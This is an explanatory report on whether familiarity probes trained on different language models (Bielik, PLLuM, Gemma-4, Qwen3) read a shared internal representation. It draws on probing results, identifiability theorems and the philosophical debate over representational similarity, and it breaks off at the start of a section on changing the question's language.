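# Do familiarity probes trained on different language models read the same internal representation?

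## What is a familiarity readout, and what has been found in each model?

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to estimate which fragment of text comes next, and a chat assistant produces its answers this way, one fragment at a time. Some people and places appear in the training text many thousands of times, others once or twice, and an invented name presumably never. The model's answers tend not to show this difference. When asked about a footballer who does not exist, a model will often still produce a confident sentence about his career, an error that researchers call hallucination.

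A familiarity readout is a score, computed from a model's internal activity, that estimates how familiar the model is with a named person or place (an entity). It can be computed before the model begins its answer. Researchers have obtained such scores from several developers' models, with broadly similar success. Whether the scores measure the same thing inside each model is still an open question, because similar success does not establish that they do.

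Two single-author preprints from July 2026 report the measurements that raise the question. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026; "the Bielik preprint") studies four sizes of Bielik, a language model built for Polish. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026; "the four-family preprint") extends the work to twelve models from four families.

### From a prompt to a score

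When a language model receives the prompt "Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence," it first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An athlete's name is 2 to 8 tokens long in the two smaller Bielik models. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. The Bielik model with 11 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) has 50 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model has 32 layers and hidden states of 1,536 numbers.

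Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, write the step from one layer to the next, leaving out some rescaling, as

h(ℓ, i) = h(ℓ−1, i) + a(ℓ, i) + m(ℓ, i)

where h(ℓ, i) is the hidden state of token i after layer ℓ. The term a comes from attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. The term m comes from the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately.

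Attention lets the hidden state at the last token of the prompt carry information about a name from several tokens earlier. Brzezinka takes all his main measurements at that last token, in a single pass through the model. Reading at the name's last token separates the groups slightly better, but a rare string of letters can disturb the activations there merely because it is rare.

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a vector in the same space. To project a hidden state h onto a direction w, one multiplies the two entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives a single number, w·h. A linear probe is a classifier that consists of little more than such a direction. From labelled examples it learns w and an offset b, and it outputs

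P(familiar) = σ(w·h + b)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model itself stays frozen throughout; only w and b change.

The usual measure of a probe's performance is AUROC, the probability that a random member of one class scores above a random member of the other. Suppose a probe gives three real names the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two invented names 0.6 and 0.2. The real name scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a real and an invented name, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it.

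### Earlier readouts

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a model to predict whether it could answer a question before it generated an answer. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model to predict the fraction that were correct, using an extra output at the question's last token. They called this output P(IK), for "I know". On new trivia questions, P(IK) in a 52-billion-parameter model separated the questions the model could answer from the rest with an AUROC of 0.864. Because they retrained the whole model along with the extra output, P(IK) is not a probe on frozen hidden states, and the retraining may have created some of the signal.

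In a side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) reflects anything specific to a model or only how hard a question is in general. They took two models of roughly equal ability, trained on different text, and found that each was better at predicting its own successes than the other's. The differences were not large, but they showed that at least part of the score was specific to the model.

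Gottesman and Geva trained a probe on a frozen language model's hidden states to predict what share of questions about an entity the model would get right. They gave the model the sentence "This document describes X" and took the hidden states at the last token of the entity's name from three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way up the model. They then rescaled and averaged these states to form the probe's input. On 3,472 entities, with about five questions each, the probe's output correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68 across six models. The popularity of the entity's Wikipedia page correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32.

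Gottesman and Geva also tested whether the probe's score changes when a model's knowledge changes. They trained one model further on paragraphs about a chosen entity, and its accuracy on that entity rose by 0.16 on average and the probe's score by 0.18. Accuracy on other entities fell, but their scores barely moved. Most of the lost accuracy could be recovered by having the middle-layer states bypass the retrained later layers, which suggests that the hidden states still contained the information but the later layers had stopped using it. This would mean that the probe's score tracked the information in the hidden states, even when the model no longer answered correctly.

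### How Brzezinka builds the two readouts

Brzezinka trains a probe at every layer to predict whether a name is well known or invented, whereas Gottesman and Geva used the share of correct answers as the label. Each of Brzezinka's probes is a logistic regression, using the formula given above, with a penalty on large weights.

In the Bielik preprint, each such probe has 84 names to learn from and between 1,536 and 4,096 weights. With that many weights, a linear classifier can fit practically any labelling of 84 names, even a random one, so its accuracy on its own training names is uninformative. Brzezinka therefore uses five-fold cross-validation, which splits the names into five groups, trains a probe on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until every name has been scored by a probe that wasn't trained on it. Each model's probe comes from the layer with the best cross-validated result.

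Choosing the best of many layers inflates the result, since some layer will do well by luck. Brzezinka measured this effect by shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, a thousand times. The 95th percentile of the best probe's score was still about 0.72 to 0.74, so a probe has to score higher than that on a dataset of this size.

The other readout, dispersion, has no weights to train. It uses the activations of the neurons inside a layer's MLP and measures how widely the activity spreads over them. With aᵢ for the activation of neuron i, the share of the activity that falls to that neuron is

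pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

and Brzezinka computes two summaries of these shares, the inverse participation ratio (IPR) and the entropy S:

IPR = Σᵢ pᵢ²  and  S = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

If a layer has four neurons with activations 1, 1, 1 and 1, every share is 0.25, the IPR is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, and the entropy is log 4, or 1.39. If the activations are instead 3, 1, 1 and 1, their squares are 9, 1, 1 and 1, so the first share is 0.75 and the other three are 0.083 each. The IPR rises to 0.58 and the entropy drops to 0.84. The reciprocal of the IPR gives the effective number of active neurons, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second. Multiplying all the activations by the same factor doesn't change the IPR or the entropy. Shuffling the neurons doesn't either, because the sums don't depend on which neuron has which share.

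The IPR comes from physics, where it distinguishes localised from spread-out states. Brzezinka initially expected that recalling something stored would produce concentrated activity and making something up would produce spread-out activity. A few neurons in large models have very large activations whatever the input, and these would dominate both sums, so he first clips activations above the 99th percentile. The cut-off matters somewhat, since on the 1.5-billion-parameter model the entropy reached an AUROC of 0.944 with this setting and between 0.890 and 0.910 with the three alternatives he tried.

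Dispersion does need labels to choose the summary and layer. For each model, Brzezinka computes both summaries at every layer and keeps the combination that best separates familiar from invented names.

### The Bielik measurements

The Bielik preprint's dataset covers athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each domain has 42 well-known entities (Lewandowski, Warsaw, Chopin), 42 real but obscure ones such as lower-league athletes and small villages, and 42 invented names that are well formed in Polish, like "Roman Lewandowicz". That makes 504 prompts per model. The prompts are in Polish and begin with "Who is", or "What is" for cities.

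Brzezinka found that the better of the two dispersion measures separated well-known from invented entities at 0.95 to 1.00 in every domain and at all four model sizes, and the probe did so at 0.99 to 1.00. The readouts do not seem to be merely detecting strange-looking names, because they separated famous from obscure athletes, all of them real, just as cleanly (0.97 to 1.00 for dispersion). Obscure and invented athletes were harder to tell apart, at 0.70 to 0.82 for dispersion and 0.82 to 0.91 for the probe. Either the readouts detect something about the invented strings, or the obscure names are slightly familiar to the models. In both cases, the readouts respond mainly to how well known an entity is, and much less to whether it exists.

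Within one model, the probe also works on domains it wasn't trained on. Brzezinka trained probes on one domain and tested them on the others, and the average AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99, depending on model size. The weak results all involved cities, with a low of 0.64, partly because the question about cities was different. When he used the same wording for writers and cities, a probe trained on writers worked almost perfectly on cities in all four models, though probes trained on cities still worked less well on writers.

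As a control, Brzezinka ran the same Polish names through two sizes of Gemma-4, a multilingual family from Google DeepMind. The probe averaged 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.91 in the larger. It was weakest on athletes and musicians, where the "well-known" names are known mainly in Poland. The larger Gemma-4 gave consistently correct answers about only 7 of the 42 famous athletes, so the "known" label probably fits Bielik's training data better than Gemma-4's.

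### Twelve models, four families

Distinguishing famous entities from invented ones had proved too easy, with the smallest Bielik model already close to the ceiling. Brzezinka therefore built a dataset covering the full range of popularity for the four-family preprint. He drew 300 real entities in each of the same four domains from Wikidata, the structured database behind Wikipedia. All have an article in the Polish Wikipedia, and he sorted them into deciles by a year's page views. The bottom decile includes stubs that nobody opened that year. He added 60 invented names per domain, for a total of 1,200 real and 240 invented entities, and chose these names so that their length in tokens barely helps distinguish them from real ones.

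All twelve models are instruction-tuned, meaning that their makers trained them further to follow requests. PLLuM is a family of Polish models made by further training non-Polish models, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo, on Polish text. Qwen3 and Gemma-4 are multilingual.

To compare real with invented names, Brzezinka used the largest model of each family and set aside 320 entities, 240 real and 80 invented. Brzezinka trained the probe only on the remaining entities, with positive examples from the top popularity deciles.

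| Family | Sizes tested (billions of parameters) | Training | Probe AUROC, largest model (95% interval) | Dispersion AUROC, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | 1.5, 4.5, 7, 11 | Polish from the outset | 0.934 (0.91–0.96) | 0.746 |
| PLLuM | 4, 8, 12 | Polish added to non-Polish models | 0.903 (0.87–0.94) | 0.707 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 ("E4B"), 12 | multilingual | 0.871 (0.83–0.91) | 0.657 |
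| Qwen3 | 1.7, 4, 14 | multilingual | 0.859 (0.81–0.91) | 0.666 |

These figures are lower than those in the Bielik preprint, probably because "real" now includes villages and minor writers that rarely appear in training text. The intervals for PLLuM, Gemma-4 and Qwen3 overlap too much to rank the three. Dispersion was nearly as good as the probe on the easy contrast, but here it scores well below the probe in every family. Both still beat a low-compute alternative, the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer, which scored between 0.41 and 0.65. The families differ more on real names alone, where scores rise with popularity in Bielik and PLLuM but hardly change in Gemma-4 and Qwen3.

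### Familiar does not mean correct

A model's hidden states can distinguish famous names from invented ones even when the model gets the facts about the famous ones wrong. In the Bielik preprint, Brzezinka had another language model grade five sampled answers about each of the 42 famous athletes. Under a strict standard, the number of athletes with all five answers correct was 0, 2, 10 and 19 as the models grew from 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. A more lenient standard gave 6, 16, 24 and 33. Yet the probe separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in all four models. The smallest model's typical error was to attribute an invented championship to a real champion.

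The same activations mostly could not distinguish correct answers from hallucinated ones among famous athletes. The results varied between models and grading thresholds, and dispersion did no better than first-token uncertainty in the largest model. A probe in that model reached 0.929, but on only 42 athletes, 9 of them with hallucinated answers, and Brzezinka himself calls this result no more than suggestive.

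In the four-family preprint, Brzezinka used the familiarity probe to predict which real entities a model would mostly get wrong. It scored 0.764 in Bielik, 0.722 in PLLuM, 0.914 in Qwen3 and 0.409 in Gemma-4. The Qwen3 and Gemma-4 scores deserve little weight, because Qwen3 answered mostly correctly about only 7 of the 240 entities, and Gemma-4 often declines to answer, which the automatic judge tended to mark as correct. Sampling five answers and measuring how much their meanings differ gave more consistent scores, from 0.76 to 0.81 across the four models.

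Familiarity and correctness are still related. In Bielik and Qwen3, the familiarity score helped predict errors even after Brzezinka controlled for page views and domain. Gottesman and Geva's work suggests that a probe trained to predict accuracy can do better, but theirs only estimates what share of questions about a subject, such as Napoleon, a model will get right, not which ones.

### One readout per model

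The same recipe produced a working readout in every family without retuning, and the best layers of Bielik and Gemma-4 lay at a similar relative depth. Brzezinka warns that similar performance and similar layers "do not establish that the families share an identical representation"; showing that would require cross-model transfer or tests of representational similarity. He trains each probe on one model's hidden states, with that model's own labelled examples, and selects each dispersion measure on one model as well. This finds whatever separates the names in that model, so it would work just as well if every family kept the information in a different form. The Bielik-11B probe cannot even be applied to Gemma-4-12B unchanged, because it has 4,096 weights and Gemma's hidden states have 3,840 entries.

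## What would it mean for two models to share one representation?

In the strictest sense, two models share a representation if they hold the same vector for the same entity. Bielik-11B and Gemma-4-12B cannot do this, because their hidden states differ in length. Two models of equal width almost certainly wouldn't either, because training starts from random numbers and nothing in it reserves, say, the 17th entry of the vector for a particular kind of information. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) point out in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, reorders the numbers in that layer without changing the function the network computes.

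If representations had to be identical to count as the same, a network and a copy with its neurons reordered would have different representations. A useful criterion has to ignore some differences, and deciding which ones is difficult.

### A model and its rotated copy

Suppose model A's hidden states have only two coordinates. The first is high for familiar entities and low for unfamiliar ones, and the second is positive for people and negative for places. Model B's hidden states are A's rotated by 90 degrees, so (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The familiarity probe for A is the direction w = (1, 0), which picks out the first coordinate.

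| Entity | State in A | State in B | A's probe applied to A | A's probe applied to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Lewandowski | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| Warsaw | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| an invented athlete | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | −2 | −1 |
| an invented city | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | −2 | 1 |

The rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so Lewandowski is 2 units from Warsaw and 4 units from the invented athlete in both models. But A's probe, applied to B, gives both cities a score of 1 and both athletes a score of −1, so it now reads entity type. Its AUROC for familiarity drops from 1 to 0.5.

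A new probe trained on B would find the direction (0, 1) and also reach an AUROC of 1. If we knew the rotation, we could get the same direction without any labels from B by rotating A's probe by 90 degrees. The failure of an unmodified probe is therefore no evidence that two models represent familiarity differently. For this reason, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) fits a map from one model's space to the other's before transferring directions between models from three families.

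### Weaker senses of "the same"

The rotated copy is one of several ways two models could share a representation. In the table below, h_A(x) and h_B(x) are the two models' hidden states for an entity x, and each condition must hold for every entity. The conditions get weaker from top to bottom, except for causal role, which is a separate requirement.

| Sense | Condition | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
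| Literal identity | h_B(x) = h_A(x) | nothing |
| Same up to reordering | h_B(x) = P h_A(x), where P only reorders entries | which position holds which number |
| Same up to rotation and scale | h_B(x) = c Q h_A(x), where Q is a rotation or reflection and c > 0 | which neurons carry a property, and how many |
| Same distances | ‖h_B(x) − h_B(y)‖ = c ‖h_A(x) − h_A(y)‖ for every pair x, y | the number of dimensions |
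| Same up to an invertible linear map | h_B(x) = M h_A(x), where M can be undone | which entities lie close together |
| Same familiarity score | w_B·h_B(x) + b_B = w_A·h_A(x) + b_A | everything else the model holds about the entity |
| Same causal role | Δr_B(x, v_B) = Δr_A(x, v_A) | where the property is readable, and how well |

In the last row, r is a measure of behaviour, such as the probability that the model declines to answer, and Δr(x, v) is the change in r when a researcher adds the direction v to the hidden state.

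Reordering the neurons does not change dispersion, Brzezinka's untrained readout, but rotating the activations can change it completely. For example, the activation vectors (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) have the same length, so some rotation turns the first into the second, and the effective number of active neurons falls from four to one. Dispersion therefore only makes sense if a model's individual neurons are meaningful units. A linear probe does not require this assumption because it can combine the neurons in any proportion.

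Requiring equal distances is almost as strict as requiring that one representation be a rotation of the other. If all the distances within one set of points match those within another, some combination of shifting, turning and mirroring lays the first set exactly over the second. The only added flexibility is that the two spaces may have different numbers of dimensions. In practice researchers use a weaker test and correlate the two sets of distances, as in representational similarity analysis. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) addresses a version of the same problem in neuroscience, where nobody knows which unit of a computational model corresponds to which channel of a brain recording. *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) relaxes the criterion further by comparing topology instead of geometry, which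 roughly means comparing which items are neighbours rather than exactly how far apart they are.

An invertible linear map may also stretch the space, and this can change which entities are neighbours. If the second entry in model A is multiplied by ten, Lewandowski moves to (2, 10) and Warsaw to (2, −10). They are now 20 units apart, while the invented athlete at (−2, 10) is still only 4 units from Lewandowski. The famous entities used to be each other's nearest neighbours, and now the athletes are. But the stretching takes nothing away from linear probes. If h_B(x) = M h_A(x), then

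w·h_A(x) = (M⁻ᵀw)·h_B(x)

where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of M with its rows and columns exchanged. For every linear probe on A there is one on B that gives exactly the same scores.

Researchers disagree about whether stretching should count as a difference. Many measures ignore any linear change, including stretching, but Kornblith and colleagues have argued that a measure should ignore only rotations and reflections, partly because the relative size of activations matters for the task. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), who describe both positions in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, regard the best choice as an open question. For a linear familiarity probe, ignoring any linear change seems the natural choice, since stretching doesn't affect what such a probe can read.

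The looser of these conditions are easy to satisfy on a small sample. A probe can fit almost any labelling of 84 names, and some linear map will nearly always take A's states for those names exactly to B's. A match is therefore evidence of a shared representation only if it also holds for entities that were not used to find the map or the direction.

### One direction and the whole space

The conditions from literal identity down to the linear map concern the entire hidden state, but the familiarity score depends on only one direction in it. Two models can agree on that direction and on little else. For example, a model C could have the same first entry as A but use the second entry for the length of the name. C and A would give every entity the same familiarity score, even though the distances between entities would differ and no linear map would turn one set of states into the other.

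Two models can also agree on nearly everything except familiarity. Suppose the type entry in A is 10 or −10 and the familiarity entry is only 1 or −1. A model D has the same type entry, but its other entry is always 0. The distance between an athlete and a city is 20 or 20.1 in A and always 20 in D, and two entities of the same type are 0 or 2 apart in A and always 0 apart in D. These distances correlate at more than 0.99 across the two models, yet D contains no information about familiarity. A linear familiarity readout uses just one direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, so a high similarity between whole spaces would not show whether two models represent familiarity the same way.

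Similarly, even within a single model, the best direction for reading a property may not be the best one for changing it. One can use a direction w as a probe, by computing w·h from the model's activation h, or for steering, by replacing h with h + a‖h‖w, where a is the steering strength. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, their results fitted the hypothesis that the best direction for steering is closer than the best direction for probing to the difference between the two class averages. If so, two models could agree on a familiarity score without using it in the same way.

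### What identical outputs would guarantee

One might hope to skip these comparisons by arguing from behaviour: if two models give the same outputs, perhaps their representations have to match. Theorems of this kind are known as identifiability results. Roeder and colleagues prove one for models that compute the probability of an output y, given an input x, as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

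In a language model, f(x) is the vector after the last layer and just before the final step, and g(y) is the learned vector for a token y that might come next. GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, have this form.

The proof is short. Dividing the probability of one token y by that of another token z cancels the sum in the denominator, and taking logarithms leaves

log p(y | x) − log p(z | x) = (g(y) − g(z))·f(x)

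If models A and B assign the same probabilities, the left-hand side is the same for both, so

(g_A(y) − g_A(z))·f_A(x) = (g_B(y) − g_B(z))·f_B(x)

Each pair of tokens gives one such equation. With M for the width of f, one collects M pairs and writes the difference vectors g(y) − g(z) as the columns of a matrix, L_A for one model and L_B for the other. The equations then become L_Aᵀ f_A(x) = L_Bᵀ f_B(x). If both matrices are invertible, it follows that

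f_A(x) = (L_Aᵀ)⁻¹ L_Bᵀ f_B(x)

for every input x, so an invertible linear map connects the two representations.

The theorem requires the two models to assign exactly the same probabilities on all inputs and their final vectors to have the same width M. It also requires M pairs of tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. Nielsen and colleagues note that language models should satisfy diversity easily, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and a width in the thousands at most. The theorem relates two learned representations to each other but, as *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out, it does not establish how either of them relates to the true factors behind the data.

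Roeder and colleagues also tested real models. They ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2 and, for each pair of models, looked for linear combinations of one model's states that correlated as strongly as possible with linear combinations of the other's. The average correlation was much higher at the last layer than at three earlier layers. The four models differ in width, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but the result is broadly in line with it. In smaller experiments with image models, the linear similarity between separately trained networks rose with the amount of data and network size.

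Real models never have exactly the same output probabilities, and Nielsen and colleagues show that an approximate match guarantees much less about their representations. They measure the gap between two models' output probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the probabilities are identical. They prove that for any gap above zero, however small, there are two models within that gap whose final representations are not related by any linear map.

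In two dimensions, their construction starts with an image classifier that arranges its classes in clusters around a circle, with the vector g for each class pointing at that class's cluster. A second classifier has the same clusters in a different order, and its g vectors have moved with them. As the g vectors of both classifiers grow longer, each classifier becomes nearly certain of the correct class, and the differences between their probabilities shrink towards zero. The clusters stay where they are, and no linear map converts one arrangement into the other. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, lengthening the g vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average correlation after the best linear alignment, which would be 1 for representations connected by a linear map, never rose above 0.001.

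Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in trained networks. They trained a classifier several times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and restricted its final representation to two dimensions. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The test losses were almost the same, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the correlation between the two representations after alignment was only 0.55. This pair is weaker evidence than the theorem because the two classifiers' outputs were not nearly identical, with a divergence of about 1.1. Two dimensions also leave little room for ten classes. In experiments on artificial data, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks learned more similar representations, which agrees with the trend that Roeder and colleagues reported.

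The KL divergence misses these differences because it gives almost no weight to outputs to which both models assign very low probability. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define another distance that compares the logarithms of all the probabilities, and they prove that a small value of it limits how dissimilar the representations can be. But the limit is only informative when the distance is below 1/(2M), where M is the dimension of the representations. That threshold is 0.25 for the two-dimensional classifiers, which were about 1.55 apart. It would be about 0.0001 for a model of width 4,096.

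None of these results covers the familiarity readouts. Brzezinka's four families do not have equal output probabilities, and because each family tokenizes text differently, those probabilities are not over the same set of outputs. Bielik-11B and Gemma-4-12B also differ in width. Most importantly, the theorems concern the vector just before the output, whereas the best layers for familiarity in Gemma-4-12B are roughly two thirds of the way through the network.

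Matching outputs are much weaker evidence about the middle of a network, because later layers can undo what earlier layers have done. Suppose one network cubes every entry of its middle-layer states and its next layer takes the cube roots. Its outputs would match those of an otherwise identical network without these two steps, but no linear map would connect the two sets of middle-layer states. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem. The theorems therefore neither guarantee nor rule out a shared representation of familiarity, and only measurements can settle the question.

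### The philosophical dispute

Philosophers argued over the same problem in the 1990s, when neural networks had only a few neurons. Paul Churchland had proposed that a concept is a region in the space of a network's possible activations. *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience* (Bickle, Mandik and Landreth, 2019) adapts a picture from his work in which boundaries divide the space into regions, and the centre of each region is the prototype of a concept. Concepts are similar if they occupy similar positions in the space.

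Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in their 1992 book *Holism* that positions can be compared only within a single space. Two spaces are the same only if they have the same dimensions, and on Churchland's account those dimensions must represent properties that matter to meaning. Before comparing two people's concepts, we would therefore have to establish that the dimensions of their spaces have the same meanings. Fodor and Lepore called this "the old semantic identity problem back again". On this view, two networks with different numbers of neurons or different connections would have no common measure.

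Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that the dimensions do not need to match. They agree with Fodor and Lepore that the meaning of a point in such a space depends on its relations to the other points, but they think it is possible to find out whether two spaces contain similar relations. Their method, which they developed further in a 2000 article, is to present the same m stimuli to both networks, compute the m(m−1)/2 distances between the resulting activations in each, and correlate the two lists. Shifts, rotations, reflections and overall scale do not affect the correlation, and the networks may have different numbers of neurons.

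Laakso and Cottrell tried the method on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the light measurements in one of four formats, such as decimal numbers or binary digits. They compare these formats to the sense organs of different species. Networks with the same input format but different random starting weights had distances that correlated at more than 0.87. For three of the four formats, the correlations between networks with different formats were still above 0.8. In a second experiment the number of hidden neurons ranged from 3 to 10, and networks of different sizes correlated at 0.93 on average if they had the same input format.

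The results for width are convincing, but those for input format are less so. The three formats that gave high correlations were already correlated with one another before training, at about 0.6 or more. Networks using the fourth format, which numbered the samples in order, correlated less with the others, at only about 0.3 in the second experiment. Laakso and Cottrell attribute that lower figure to shorter training. All the networks also learned the same five labels. Their single hidden layer fed directly into the output, so it had to separate the colours, whereas the middle layers of a language model are under no such direct pressure.

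Churchland replied to Fodor and Lepore in 1993, 1996 and 1998. In the last reply, he held that two networks share concepts to the extent that their prototypes are arranged the same way relative to one another, whatever the dimensions of the two spaces. Townsend (2023), who extends Laakso and Cottrell's method to compare networks with more varied designs, classes this view as a structural account of representation.

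Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, reject similarity as a substitute for identity. They argue that a theory of meaning should state when a sentence is true, and sentences with similar meanings can be true under different conditions. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false of a Nixon in a coma. Similarity fails in explanations of behaviour too, since someone who wants a diamond may have no interest in a stone that merely resembles one. Fodor and Lepore also argue that similarity is lost when words combine into sentences, so it could not explain how a sentence's meaning depends on its parts. The general problem is that similarity, unlike identity, is always similarity in some respect, and which respect can matter a great deal. They add that nobody has any idea how to construct the required notion of similarity, and that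 Churchland's reply misses the point.

Laakso and Cottrell's measure can compare spaces with different numbers of dimensions, but it may not measure meaning. It relies on Churchland's assumption that distances between activations capture content, which Fodor and Lepore dispute. The question about familiarity doesn't depend on who is right, because "Warsaw" need not have the same meaning in Bielik and Gemma-4. But we do need to specify how the models should be similar, and a correlation over all distances doesn't do that, as models A and D showed.

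### A shared direction for familiarity

In this report, two models A and B share a representation of familiarity if a direction in A corresponds to a direction in B and both track familiarity. The correspondence between the two spaces has to come from data without familiarity labels, because training on B's own labels would find a working direction even if the models shared no representation. The two directions should also rank new entities in the same order, to the extent that the models are equally familiar with them.

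This last condition is necessary because models are trained on different text. Gemma-4's training data presumably included less about minor Polish athletes than Bielik's, so Gemma-4 could represent familiarity exactly as Bielik does and still give these athletes lower scores. The stronger claim that the direction also has the same causal role in both models, for instance in making them decline to answer, would need its own test.

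## Why do similar accuracy and similar layer depth not show a shared representation?

If two models share a representation of familiarity, corresponding directions should rank new entities in roughly the same order. AUROC does not measure this agreement, because shuffling one model's scores among the real names, or among the invented names, leaves its AUROC unchanged.

### Two scores with equal AUROC

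Suppose half the names in a test set are well known and half are invented. Models A and B give each name x the scores

s_A(x) = m(x) + e_A(x)  and  s_B(x) = m(x) + e_B(x)

where m(x) is 1 for a well-known name and −1 for an invented one. The terms e_A and e_B are normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and A's noise is unrelated to B's.

A's AUROC is the probability that a random well-known name scores higher than a random invented one. The well-known name scores 2 higher on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of √2 because the variances of the two noise terms add. The probability is Φ(2/√2), or about 0.92, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The same calculation gives 0.92 for B.

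Across all the names, each score has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1, which comes entirely from m, so their correlation is 0.5. Among the well-known names alone, m is constant and only the noise varies, so the correlation is 0. The well-known athlete with the highest score from A could be anywhere in B's ranking of the well-known athletes. The two scores are correlated only because both probes learned from the labels which group a name belongs to.

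If the two noise terms instead correlate at r, the scores correlate at r within each group and at (1 + r)/2 overall. The AUROC is 0.92 for every value of r, from r = 1, where the scores are identical, to r = −1, where the models rank the members of each group in opposite orders.

The overall correlation between two probes' scores becomes less informative as the probes become more accurate. At an AUROC of 0.99, the average scores for famous and invented names are about 3.3 standard deviations apart, and two probes' scores correlate at 0.73 even if their noise is unrelated. Two very accurate probes will therefore always appear to agree when compared over a mixture of both groups. Testing whether they share anything beyond the labels requires comparing their scores among only famous names or only invented names.

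### Gradation

Something like this happens in the largest models of the four families. Their probes separate real from invented names with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.93, but among the real names, the scores follow popularity much more closely in some families than in others. Brzezinka measured this as gradation, the rank correlation between an entity's familiarity score and its Wikipedia page views. A gradation of 1 means the scores rank the real entities in exact order of popularity, and 0 means they are unrelated to it. The figures below are averages over athletes, cities, writers and musicians.

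| Model | Gradation of the probe | Gradation of dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik-1.5B | 0.351 | 0.367 |
| Bielik-4.5B | 0.431 | 0.434 |
| Bielik-7B | 0.441 | 0.405 |
| Bielik-11B | 0.567 | 0.381 |
| PLLuM-4B | 0.294 | −0.002 |
| PLLuM-8B | 0.359 | 0.280 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.277 | 0.273 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.093 | 0.111 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.092 | 0.189 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.076 | 0.039 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.005 | 0.164 |
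| Qwen3-14B | 0.111 | 0.130 |

The probe's gradation is 0.57 in Bielik-11B, 0.28 in PLLuM-12B, 0.11 in Qwen3-14B and 0.09 in Gemma-4-12B. In Bielik-11B, the score rises across the whole range of popularity. In Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-14B, the probe scores invented names lower than real ones, but scores the least visited real entities about as high as the most visited.

Training on Polish text seems to matter much more than model size. Brzezinka measured a gradation of 0.10 in Mistral NeMo and 0.28 in PLLuM-12B, which is built on it. For Llama 3.1 and PLLuM-8B, the figures are 0.19 and 0.36. Qwen3 stays near zero from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, so model size doesn't explain the difference.

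These differences do not prove that the families represent familiarity differently, because the models were presumably trained on different amounts of text about minor Polish people and places. But they do show that an AUROC of about 0.9 is not enough to establish a shared representation.

Equal gradation wouldn't settle the matter either. If the scores of two models correlate with popularity at a and b, their correlation with each other can lie anywhere in the range

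ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If two models both have a gradation of 0.57, the correlation between their scores could be anywhere from −0.35 to 1. For Bielik-11B and Gemma-4-12B, it could be anywhere from −0.77 to 0.87, so we can tell almost nothing from the published figures about whether the two models agree on individual entities. Correlating their scores for the same 1,200 real entities would measure this directly, but Brzezinka does not report that comparison.

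The probe and dispersion can also disagree within a single model. In PLLuM-4B, the probe's gradation is 0.294 and dispersion's is −0.002, so the two scores cannot rank the real entities in the same way. Brzezinka's layer selection for dispersion, if anything, tends to favour layers with high gradation, so it is unlikely to explain why dispersion lacks it. In Gemma-4-12B, by contrast, dispersion follows popularity better than the probe does. Two familiarity readouts can therefore measure partly different things even in one model, so readouts in different models can too.

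### Changing the language of the question

Another way to compare readouts is to change something that should not matter and see how each readout changes. Brzezinka changed the language of the question for the four Bielik models and the two Gemma-4 models, using the 504 prompts from his earlier dataset. He replaced the Polish words around each name with English ones ("Who is" for "Kim jest") and left the name unchanged. He then trained a probe on the questions in one language and tested it on those in the other.

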